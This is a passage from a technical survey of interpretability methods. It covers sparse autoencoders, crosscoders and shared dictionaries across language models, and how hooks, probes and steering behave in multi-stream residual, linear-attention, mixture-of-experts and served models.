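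Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models using 800 reasoning problems. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions the probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved. Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

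The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. A probe that is only three percentage points more accurate than guessing may have missed the directions the models use. In that case, removing the directions it found would change few answers.

Their baseline is more informative because it shows that a high raw score doesn't require training. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. They report that similarity falls from 0.875 in the layers before correctness becomes readable to 0.274 in the layers after it, and infer that models process their inputs similarly but reason differently. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. They didn't correct for width either, although some of their comparisons used only about 200 problems and vectors thousands of numbers long.

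A modest version of the convergence claim therefore holds up best, namely that capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar to each other. This may help explain why fitted maps can carry directions between models, but it doesn't establish whether the models share individual features.

### Why a sparse autoencoder fits one layer of one model

Most research on matching features uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE encodes an activation x as feature values f and reconstructs it as x̂:

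```
f = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b
minimise  ‖x − x̂‖²
```

The vector f has one entry per feature, often tens of thousands in all. TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training on a large amount of text adjusts the matrices until a few features can reconstruct most activations. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

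An SAE's matrices fit only a residual stream of the same width as the one it was trained on. They also depend on what each direction means at the training layer, so an SAE for layer 12 may not work at layer 20 of the same model. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn partly different features, so a feature with no match in another model may be an artifact of one SAE.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

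Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models at a time on the same text and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. This requires a shared tokenizer, so they compared only closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma 2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

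They then tested whether the paired features' directions were arranged similarly in the two models. Between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a similarity score that ignores rotation was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195. As with whole activations, the broad arrangement matched better than the distances.

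Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related, but only 7% of pairs passed the filters, and the first score was 0.3. The SAEs may partly explain this, because one had twice as many features as the other and a different activation function. Another possible reason is that Lan and colleagues compared a late layer, and late layers also matched less well than middle ones in the other models.

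Some arrangements of features recur in less closely related models. Lan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

### Moving an SAE through a map

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole SAEs between models of the same family. They fitted one linear map from the small model to the large one and another back. An activation from the large model passes through the map to the small model, then the small model's SAE, then the map back to the large model. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant offset, merging them into the SAE's own matrices gives an SAE for the large model.

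A sparse autoencoder (SAE) moved from one model to another works poorly without further training. The original SAE for Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance in activations unexplained, and the version moved to the 9B model left 42%. One reason is that the moved SAE can reach only 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions, because the 2B model has only 2,304. The moved SAE is still a good starting point for training. In two small Pythia models, training from the moved SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

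Chen and colleagues moved features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium to see which ones transfer. They called a feature structural if it still fired after another model rewrote the sentence with the same structure but a different meaning. One example is a feature for the last comma in a list. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A few features with known functions, such as one that increases a head's attention to the first token, kept those functions after the move.

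Their steering results for Gemma 2 vary even more. The table shows how often steering made the model answer English prompts in another language.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
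| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 63% | 9% | 62% |

The results for the 2B model are a safer guide than those for the 9B model. In the 2B model, the German and French vectors transferred almost fully, while the Hungarian one hardly transferred at all. In the 9B model, a fault in one batch of runs probably explains why the carried vectors for French and Portuguese seem far better than the native ones. For nine languages, the native vector worked in at most 9% of answers, and these languages are consecutive in the alphabetical list of language codes, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro).

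### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Matching features after training leaves researchers with two dictionaries that may differ by chance. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share the feature values f (constant offsets omitted):

```
f   = TopK(average of W_enc,A x_A and W_enc,B x_B)
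x̂_A = W_dec,A f
x̂_B = W_dec,B f
```

Every feature i then has one direction in each model, d_A and d_B. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature more:

`R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)`

An R of 0.5 means that both models use a feature equally, and an R of 1 means that only model A uses it. Training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and found that even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. They therefore built a version of the crosscoder that reserves part of the dictionary for each model and blocks the other model from using it.

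One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's features included one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they hadn't known to look for.

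Finding these features took a lot of sifting, because most features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower political features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to produce leads and then checking them with other tests.

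Finding a feature in Qwen's reserved part also doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no matching direction. They tested this by carrying each feature through a linear map, steering the other model with it, and having a judge model compare the results. But a feature may fail this test because the map's training text rarely mentions the topic, as the coverage results for refusal showed.

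### One dictionary for many models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Unlike earlier shared dictionaries, the dictionary works well when only one of the models is running. It explained 80.3% of the variation in activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

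Training pushes the four encoders to pick the same features, so some of their agreement is expected. Labels and steering effects are better evidence because the training didn't target them. Clear labels written for one model usually fit the others, though only 30% of the features tested had a label clear enough to count. Steering effects matched less well, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models on a score for how strongly each feature influences the output. A feature can therefore respond to the same text in Llama and Qwen but affect their outputs somewhat differently.

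*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly translates four models' activations into a common space and trains one SAE there. When the researchers later added an OLMo model, its active features overlapped with those of the other four models as much as the four models' features overlapped with one another.

### Do circuits recur?

A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, that together carry out a task. The best-known example is the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found "name-mover" heads that produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads that suppress the wrong one. According to *MIB* (2025), the S-inhibition heads are heads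 3 and 9 in layer 7 and heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, and they use both the position of the repeated name and the name itself.

Induction heads are simpler and more widespread. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and raises the probability of "B". Elhage and colleagues described them in two-layer toy models.

Induction heads recur in newer model families. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how they work with "context-matching" heads, which track which hidden pattern generated the text. The paper repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. All four had both types of head, and ablating the context-matching heads affected the induction heads and the model's accuracy, with random heads as a control. The study identified heads by their function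 because head numbers don't correspond across models. The result shows that the same types of head recur and depend on each other, but not that every step between them is the same.

Circuits may be more compact in some model families than in others. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits for indirect objects, induction and factual recall in three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5, and its title attributes the differences to architecture. But the two families also differ in training data, so comparing them can't establish that architecture is the cause. Usama and Chang also argue that findings about attention heads may not carry over to models with shared key-value heads. But they give Qwen2.5 1.5B as an example of a model without shared heads, while *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that it has only 2 key-value heads for its 12 query heads.

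### Which models have published SAEs?

An auditor can download SAEs for several widely used families:

| Model | Published SAEs | How they limit active features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI's SAEs | TopK |
| Pythia | EleutherAI's SAEs | TopK |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma Scope | Learned threshold for each feature |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma Scope 2 | Learned threshold for each feature |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | TopK |
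| Qwen | Qwen-Scope | TopK |

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) cites Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 and the Llama and Qwen SAEs. Before using an SAE, an auditor should check the exact model version, the layer and any preprocessing. For example, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 take activations that have already gone through LayerNorm, so Chen and colleagues couldn't easily move them with maps fitted on raw activations.

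What an auditor has to train for a model without an SAE depends on its closest relative:

- **A fine-tuned version of a model that has one.** The existing SAE may work as it is. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat versions.
- **A larger model in the same family.** The auditor can fit the two maps, move the smaller model's SAE and continue training. In the Pythia experiments, fitting the maps took about 1% as much computation as training an SAE from scratch on 4 billion tokens.
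- **A model from a new family.** With a shared dictionary, the auditor trains only a new encoder, decoder and offsets, and keeps the existing labels. Ognev and colleagues did this for Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different attention mechanism in three quarters of its layers, and reached 97% of a separate SAE's explained variance. They tested only small models, English text and mainly one depth, about 85% of the way through. For a larger model or another layer, the auditor would probably have to train and label an SAE from scratch.

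In each case, the auditor should measure how much of the variation in the new model's activations the SAE explains, and how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Even with good scores, an SAE frozen before the new model existed may have no feature for a behaviour that only the new model has. An auditor looking for such behaviour needs a crosscoder or a newly trained SAE.

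## What can a hook see when a model has several residual streams or stores information elsewhere?

The tools described so far were built for models that carry one residual vector per token. DeepSeek-V4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Tencent's Hy4-preview, three large open-weight models released in 2026, carry four. Researchers can still attach hooks to these models, but they have to decide which of the four vectors to read or edit. A hook on a layer's output can also miss information that a model keeps elsewhere, such as a memory that passes from token to token.

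### How hyper-connections work

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Let X be a matrix with four rows, one for each stream. A sublayer F updates it as follows:

```
X_next = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)
```

H_pre holds four read weights, which combine the streams into one vector of normal width for the sublayer to process. H_post holds four write weights, which set how much of the output goes into each stream. H_res is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all three from X, so they vary from token to token. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary `x + F(x)`.

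Multiplying by a new H_res at every sublayer can make the streams grow out of control. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured a gain of nearly 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. They introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which force the entries of H_res to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Mixing then only redistributes what the streams already contain, and the largest gain fell to about 1.6. mHC also keeps each read weight between 0 and 1 and each write weight between 0 and 2.

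*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes two models that use mHC with four streams. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that each model copies the token embedding into all four streams at the start, and that after the last layer a separate set of learned weights merges them into one vector for the final normalisation and output matrix.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a different design, the gated residual. It has four streams, called branches, and no mixing matrix, because mixing brought no significant improvement once reading and writing were flexible enough. To read the branches, the model normalises each one, multiplies every coordinate by its own gate between 0 and 1, and averages the results. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* lists four streams with "identity Hyper-Connections", which suggests that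 H_res is fixed as the identity matrix and doesn't mix the streams.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Hy4-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284B | 125B, plus 51B in lookup tables | 770B |
| Layers | 43 | 48 | 78 |
| Streams × width | 4 × 4,096 | 4 × 2,560 | 4 × 6,144 |
| Mixing between streams | Learned, rows and columns sum to 1 | None | Apparently none |
| Read weights | One per stream | One per coordinate of each stream | Not specified |

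Later models may have more streams. *xHC* (2026) reports better results with 16 streams than with four in an 18B model. Each sublayer reads all 16 but updates only four.

### Which vector should a researcher read?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four residual streams of 4,096 numbers each, so the residual state of one token consists of 16,384 numbers. A researcher training a probe can join the four streams into one long vector, which keeps all the information but gives the probe four times as many weights to fit as a single stream would. With few labelled examples, this larger probe is more likely to rely on directions that the model doesn't use.

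Another choice is H_pre X, the vector that a sublayer receives. It has the usual width, and a hook on the sublayer's input can capture it, usually after normalisation. But it shows only what that one sublayer reads. A stream with a read weight near zero barely appears in it, even if a later layer reads that stream heavily.

The average of the four streams behaves most like an ordinary residual stream. Because the columns of H_res sum to 1, mixing leaves the total across streams unchanged:

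```
sum of streams after = sum of streams before + (sum of write weights) × F(H_pre X)
```

The average is therefore a running sum of sublayer outputs, each scaled by its write weights. In practice the column sums are slightly off, because the model computes H_res in 20 rounds of rescaling that end with the rows. But sublayers don't have to read the average. If one stream contains a direction and another contains its negative, the two cancel in the average, but a sublayer that reads mainly the first stream still receives the direction.

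Using the logit lens involves a similar choice. Applying the output matrix to one stream skips the step that merges all four, so the result may not resemble anything the model would predict. Merging the streams first with the model's own weights is closer to its real output step, but the model learned those weights for the last layer. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) read each stream separately in a model that gained its extra streams during fine-tuning. On prompts with an obvious completion, the streams showed little specialisation. When the study disabled one stream's routing at a time, the stream that mattered most depended on the prompt.

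An existing sparse autoencoder built for a single stream also has the wrong shape for the full state. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) instead trained crosscoders, treating the four streams of one layer as four models. Each feature has one direction per stream, and the longest shows which stream the feature mainly resides in.

### Steering one stream or all four

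Suppose a hook adds a steering vector v to the streams just before a sublayer. The constraint on H_res determines what happens to v on the path around that sublayer:

```
v added to every stream:   H_res (X + 1vᵀ)   = H_res X + 1vᵀ
v added to stream j only:  H_res (X + e_j vᵀ) = H_res X + (column j of H_res) vᵀ
```

Here 1 is a column of four ones, and e_j is a column with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. In the first line, multiplying H_res by the column of ones gives its row sums, which are all 1, so v is unchanged in every stream. In the second line, mixing spreads v over the streams according to the weights in column j of H_res.

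The sublayer itself receives v multiplied by the read weights of the edited streams. With read weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the results are:

| Streams edited | Amount of v in the sublayer's input |
|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 0.7v |
| Stream 2 | 0.2v |
| Stream 3 | 0.1v |
| Stream 4 | 0 |
| All four | 1.0v |

An edit to stream 4 has no immediate effect here, but a later sublayer may read that stream. An edit to stream 1 can affect the current sublayer but have little effect on the next. Suppose mixing leaves 0.9v in stream 1 and moves 0.1v to stream 2, and the next sublayer has read weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0. It receives only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.11 of v by this path. If all four streams had been edited, it would still receive all of v.

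DeepSeek computes each read weight with its own sigmoid, so none is exactly 0 and the four needn't sum to 1. If they sum to 0.5 at one sublayer and 2 at another, the same edit to all four streams puts four times as much of v into the second sublayer's input as into the first's. Each sublayer then normalises its input, so the edit's effect also depends on the size of the rest of that input.

These calculations hold the weights fixed, but the edit changes X, and the model computes its weights from X. If p is the list of read weights without the edit and p′ the list with it, adding v to every stream changes the sublayer's input by:

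`(sum of p′) v + (p′ − p) X`

The second term is unrelated to the direction of v and can be larger than the first. Suppose stream 1 holds (10, 0), stream 2 holds (0, 10) and the other two are empty. With read weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the sublayer reads (7, 2). If the edit shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.3, the sublayer reads (6, 3), not counting v itself. The shift in weights has changed the input by a vector of length 1.4, which is more than a steering vector of length 1 would contribute if the weights sum to 1.

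A researcher can separate the two effects by running the edit twice, once normally and once with the weights frozen at their values from an unedited run. If the behaviour changes only in the normal run, the edit worked by rerouting information, and the direction of v may not represent the concept. Random controls should also be run both ways. They should be added to the same streams as v, because adding v to all four streams changes the full state by twice the length of v.

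Ablating a direction r is simpler. If a hook removes r from all four streams, mixing can't bring it back, because every new stream is a weighted sum of streams that no longer contain it. Only a later sublayer can write r again. If the hook removes r from only one stream, mixing can add it back from the others.

DeepSeek has already changed some of these details in V4.1-Flash, where, according to Raschka, each sublayer uses read weights that the previous sublayer computed. An edit between the two therefore can't change how the next sublayer reads the streams, but it can still change how that sublayer mixes and writes them. Code written for V4 that recomputes the read weights from the current state would get the wrong weights on V4.1-Flash.

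Qwen's gated residual distorts an edit before it reaches the sublayer, even when a hook adds the vector v to all four branches. The model first divides each branch by its size, so v has a larger effect in a small branch than in a large one. The gates then scale each coordinate separately. If v is (1, 1) and the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the sublayer receives a vector along (0.9, 0.1), which points about 39 degrees away from v. The branches never mix, though, so whatever a hook adds to one branch stays there.

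### Are the streams interchangeable?

If all the streams contained the same information, a researcher could read any one of them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested this on a 781-million-parameter mHC model that they trained and released. They first ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing weights. Then they set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, restored one of the two, and measured how much of the damage disappeared:

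`recovery = 1 − (KL with one stream restored) / (KL with both at zero)`

KL compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. The weights stayed frozen throughout, so rerouting couldn't affect the result. These are the averages over all layers:

| Pair set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
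| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Stream 1 is the weaker stream in every pair that includes it. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations by centred kernel alignment, yet restoring stream 3 recovered 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that one stream can replace another.

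Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 repairs most of the damage, but this doesn't quite establish that the two are redundant, which is how Peng and colleagues describe them. For small disturbances, KL grows roughly with the square of the disturbance. If each stream caused half of the same change in the output, restoring one would halve the change and reduce KL by about 75%, even though neither had replaced the other. The study also couldn't test where the model stores facts, because the model passed a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

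Alimaskina and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in small models trained with a variant of mHC that needs less compute. One stream supplied most of each sublayer's input, received most of its output, and contained most of the crosscoder features from layer 4 onward. Mixing had nearly stopped after the first layers. Training a medium-sized model with most of its mixing matrices fixed to the identity, which leaves the streams unmixed, slightly improved its perplexity, from 26.2 to 25.9. In such a model, a hook on the dominant stream would capture almost everything that matters.

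### What the streams do in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The pattern changes in a large model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, a study from Huawei, recorded the read, write and mixing weights at all 86 sublayers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text. To count the streams in use, they scaled each set of four weights to sum to 1 and computed:

`effective streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)`

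The result is 4 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one stream has all the weight. The read weights in the steering example, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, give 1.85. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

The dominant stream changes with depth. Either stream 0 or stream 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the model, and either stream 2 or stream 3 did at 36 of the 42 in the second half. The stream with the largest write weight differed from the one with the largest read weight at 38% of sublayers. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between streams was only 0.40. A probe fitted to the dominant stream at layer 10 may therefore be reading a minor stream at layer 30, and a steering vector added to one stream may have less effect as the model shifts to other streams.

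Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights in the running model, without retraining it:

| Change | Perplexity | Increase | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | – | 84.2% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% | Not reported |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% | 84.3% |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 11.18 | 0.2% | 84.0% |
| Three largest read weights kept | 11.42 | 2.4% | 83.8% |
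| Two largest read weights kept | 12.51 | 12.1% | 81.3% |
| Two largest write weights kept | 12.72 | 14.0% | 77.6% |

The early mixing between streams matters a great deal, but its variation from token to token hardly matters. When steering, a researcher could therefore estimate how an edit to one stream will spread by multiplying the average mixing matrices. In the second half of the model, an edit will mostly stay in the stream where the hook made it.

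A researcher can't ignore two of the four streams just because the average number of effective streams is two. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 96% to 58%. The least-used stream also changes from one sublayer to the next, so no single stream is safe to drop. These results cover one version of one model on ordinary text and benchmarks, and the model might use the streams differently on a harmful request or an agent transcript.

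The Qwen team found another division of labour among branches in smaller test models with gated residuals. Because the branches don't mix, each one is the token embedding plus a weighted sum of earlier outputs, so the team could calculate exactly how much each sublayer contributed to the input of every later one. In all five models it examined, one branch carried information over long distances, typically 11 layers, and the other three mostly passed it between nearby layers. In a 20-layer model, the first layer's linear-attention output made up 14% of the input to layer 15's attention, compared with 2% in an otherwise identical model with one stream.

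Chance in training determines which stream takes the long-distance role. Alimaskina and colleagues point out that renumbering the streams and rearranging their weights to match leaves an mHC model's output unchanged. Stream 2 in one model therefore need not correspond to stream 2 in another, so a map between two such models has to be fitted to all the streams together.

Researchers can also assign the roles through training. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added mHC to a text-search model and trained half of the streams to match exact words and half to match meaning. The two groups behaved alike through most of the network and separated only in the final layers. When all the streams shared both goals, they stayed very similar throughout, unlike those in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

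### Memory in linear-attention layers

Ordinary attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 36 of the 48 layers instead use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses the earlier text into a matrix S of fixed size. At each token, every head updates its matrix and then reads from it:

```
S_old = α S_previous              # fade the old memory
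error = v − S_oldᵀ k              # compare the new value with what key k returns
S     = S_old + β k errorᵀ        # correct part of the difference
y     = Sᵀ q                      # read the memory with query q
```

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. With no fading and β = 0.5, storing the value 8 under a new key of length 1 leaves 4 in memory. Storing 8 again under the same key raises the stored value to 6.

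A hook on the layer's output captures only what the current query retrieves from S, after further processing. Suppose the model stores a password at token 5 and uses it at token 500. The layer's output at tokens 6 to 499 may show no trace of the password, although S contains it throughout. The output at token 5 may show that the password was stored, but not whether later tokens have overwritten it. To find out, a researcher has to save S itself, for each head and layer, and test what different queries retrieve.

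This also complicates activation patching. Replacing the residual stream at token 500 leaves the memory of the first 499 tokens in place, so the original prompt can still influence the answer. A full test would replace S as well. And if a hook steers the model while it reads a prompt, removing the hook doesn't undo what the steered tokens wrote into S. The researcher has to clear the memory and process the prompt again. (The stored keys and values of ordinary attention cause the same problem.)

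These layers have no attention table. The other 12 use sparse attention, in which a small scoring network selects the tokens that attention may use. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a post by developers of the SGLang serving software, gives the limit as 2,051 tokens per query. In a longer text, most tokens get zero weight because the scoring network did not select them, and only a hook on that network can show how close they came to being selected.

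The Qwen team's branch analysis gives some evidence of how the two kinds of layer work together. The long-distance branch mostly carries output from an early linear-attention layer to the later attention layers. The team suggests that these attention layers recover context that linear attention has compressed away. It tested this by tracing contributions rather than altering S, so the analysis doesn't show what any particular memory contains.

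### Expert routing

All three models replace most or all of their feed-forward sublayers with a mixture of experts, a large set of small feed-forward networks of which only a few run for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts per layer and uses 10 for each token. Hy4-preview has 256 and uses 8, plus one that always runs. A hook on the sublayer's output captures the combined result but doesn't show which experts produced it.

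A small edit can abruptly change which experts a model selects. If the model uses the ten highest-scoring experts, and the tenth and eleventh score 0.301 and 0.300, a tiny steering vector can swap them, so a different expert processes the token. If an effect jumps at a certain steering strength, such a swap may be the cause. To check, the researcher can record the selected experts with and without the edit, then repeat the edit with the original selection held fixed.

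In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula called a hash determines the experts from the token's identity alone, so an edit to the residual streams can't change which experts run there. Two prompts with the same meaning but different words can also use different experts in these layers, and a probe may pick up that difference instead of the property the researcher wants to study.

### Lookup tables

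Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also adds vectors from lookup tables at its second layer. For each token, it looks up eight rows using the last two tokens and eight more using the last three. It joins these 16 rows into one vector and uses the current state to set how much of it each branch receives. The tables add 51 billion parameters to the 125 billion elsewhere in the model, which increases its capacity with little extra computation.

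The added vectors become part of the residual state, so a hook on a later layer captures them. However, the lookup can interfere with edits made before it. In the earlier patching example, one prompt is about the capital of France and another is about the capital of Italy. If a researcher copies the first layer's activation for "Italy" into the France prompt, the lookup still uses the word "France". It adds table rows for phrases containing "France" at that token and the next two, and a further step carries some of this information to later tokens. The researcher may conclude that the model ignores the patched activation, when in fact the lookup has added information about the original word back in.

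Patching after the second layer avoids part of this problem, provided the researcher replaces all the affected tokens. Another option is to hook the lookup and replace its output too. The section on hooking tools recommends checking a hook by adding up a layer's parts, but in this model's second layer the sum won't match the whole unless it includes the lookup.

The Qwen team measured how much the tables improve benchmark scores but did not test what individual rows represent. Adding the tables to a test model raised its average score from 45.4 to 47.9. Larger tables kept improving scores on Chinese benchmarks, while several other scores levelled off.

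### Which tools and safety tests exist?

Ordinary PyTorch hooks work on at least one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zhao and colleagues recorded and changed its streams using only PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Tencent says Transformers can also load Hy4-preview.

Multiple residual streams are harder to support in libraries that give every model the same hook names, because a name such as `hook_resid_post` refers to one vector per token. An adapter for a four-stream model has to map the name to one stream or return all four. Researchers who use TransformerLens or NNsight should check how the library handles this before trusting the result, even if the model loads without an error.

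A slower implementation that carries out each step separately is easier to study than fast serving software. According to LMSYS, SGLang combines the steps that read Qwen's branches into a few operations on the graphics card, so the gate values never reach main graphics memory, where a hook could copy them.

Evidence on safety tools is much thinner for multi-stream models than for the other architectural changes. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use Gated DeltaNet in most layers but have a single residual stream, and standard tools work on them. Sadeghi and Becker's probes and the steering directions of Bonás and colleagues worked on Qwen3.5 models, and Luo and colleagues steered DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Residual-stream probes and steering can therefore work in models with linear attention or expert routing, even though these tools miss part of what the model stores.

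The studies of four-stream models by Peng, Alimaskina, Zhao and the Qwen team measured predictions, benchmark scores and the flow of information, but none tested a deception probe, a refusal direction or any other safety tool. The studies that transferred directions between models used single-stream models. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) borrows from a related residual design to spread a steering vector over many layers with learned weights, but it applies that design to the added vector, not to the model's own residual stream. Researchers could already use Zhao and colleagues' hooks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test whether a refusal direction works better in one stream, in all four or in the sublayer's input.

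## Can the largest models be hooked, and by whom?

Researchers have attached hooks to open-weight models with a trillion parameters. Models of that size don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so researchers run them on a serving engine, software that spreads a model over many GPUs and answers many requests at once. A hook written for a single GPU often fails there or slows the engine down badly. Outside researchers don't have permission to hook the strongest closed models, whose public APIs don't return activations.

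### Why an ordinary hook fails on a serving engine

Serving engines such as the open-source vLLM are fast because they reorganise the model's computation, and each change affects what a hook receives.

Inference engines often split each weight matrix across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sublayer's output, and the GPUs add up their parts before the result enters the residual stream. A hook inside the sublayer may capture only one GPU's share. The residual stream is the same on every GPU, so a hook can read it from any one of them but must make the same edit on all of them. *vLLM-Lens* describes a plugin from the UK's AI Security Institute that works this way.

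Engines also fuse several steps into one GPU operation, as FlashAttention does. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer returns its feed-forward output and the rest of the stream separately, and the next fused step adds them. A hook that reads only the first returned value gets the feed-forward output without the rest of the stream. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a library for running probes on live models, includes a test for this mistake.

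An engine can save time between steps by recording a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it for each new token. An ordinary PyTorch hook is Python code outside the recording, so it doesn't run during the replay. Researchers can turn the graphs off, which slows the model, or build the copying and editing of activations into the recording.

When a model generates text, the engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes only the newest token. A hook therefore receives the whole prompt once and then one token at a time. Code that reads position 5 works on the prompt but fails on the first generated token. The engine may also reuse stored keys and values when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The model then skips the shared tokens, so an ordinary hook captures nothing for them.

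Finally, vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one list. If three users' requests contribute 5, 1 and 1 tokens to a step, the hook receives seven vectors, and code that edits all seven would steer all three users' answers. The vLLM-Lens plugin looks up where each request starts (here at positions 0, 5 and 6) and applies each edit only to the request it was meant for.

### How much data the activations take up

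Saving the residual stream at every layer of an 80-layer model with a width of 8,192, for a text of 1,000 tokens, takes:

`80 layers × 1,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.31 GB`

The text itself takes up a few kilobytes, but the activations for 10,000 such texts would fill 13 terabytes. Multi-stream models need more storage, about 3.8 GB per 1,000 tokens for all four streams of Hy4-preview. Many of the tools described earlier need much less because they read only the last token's activations. Saving those at all 80 layers takes 1.3 MB per text.

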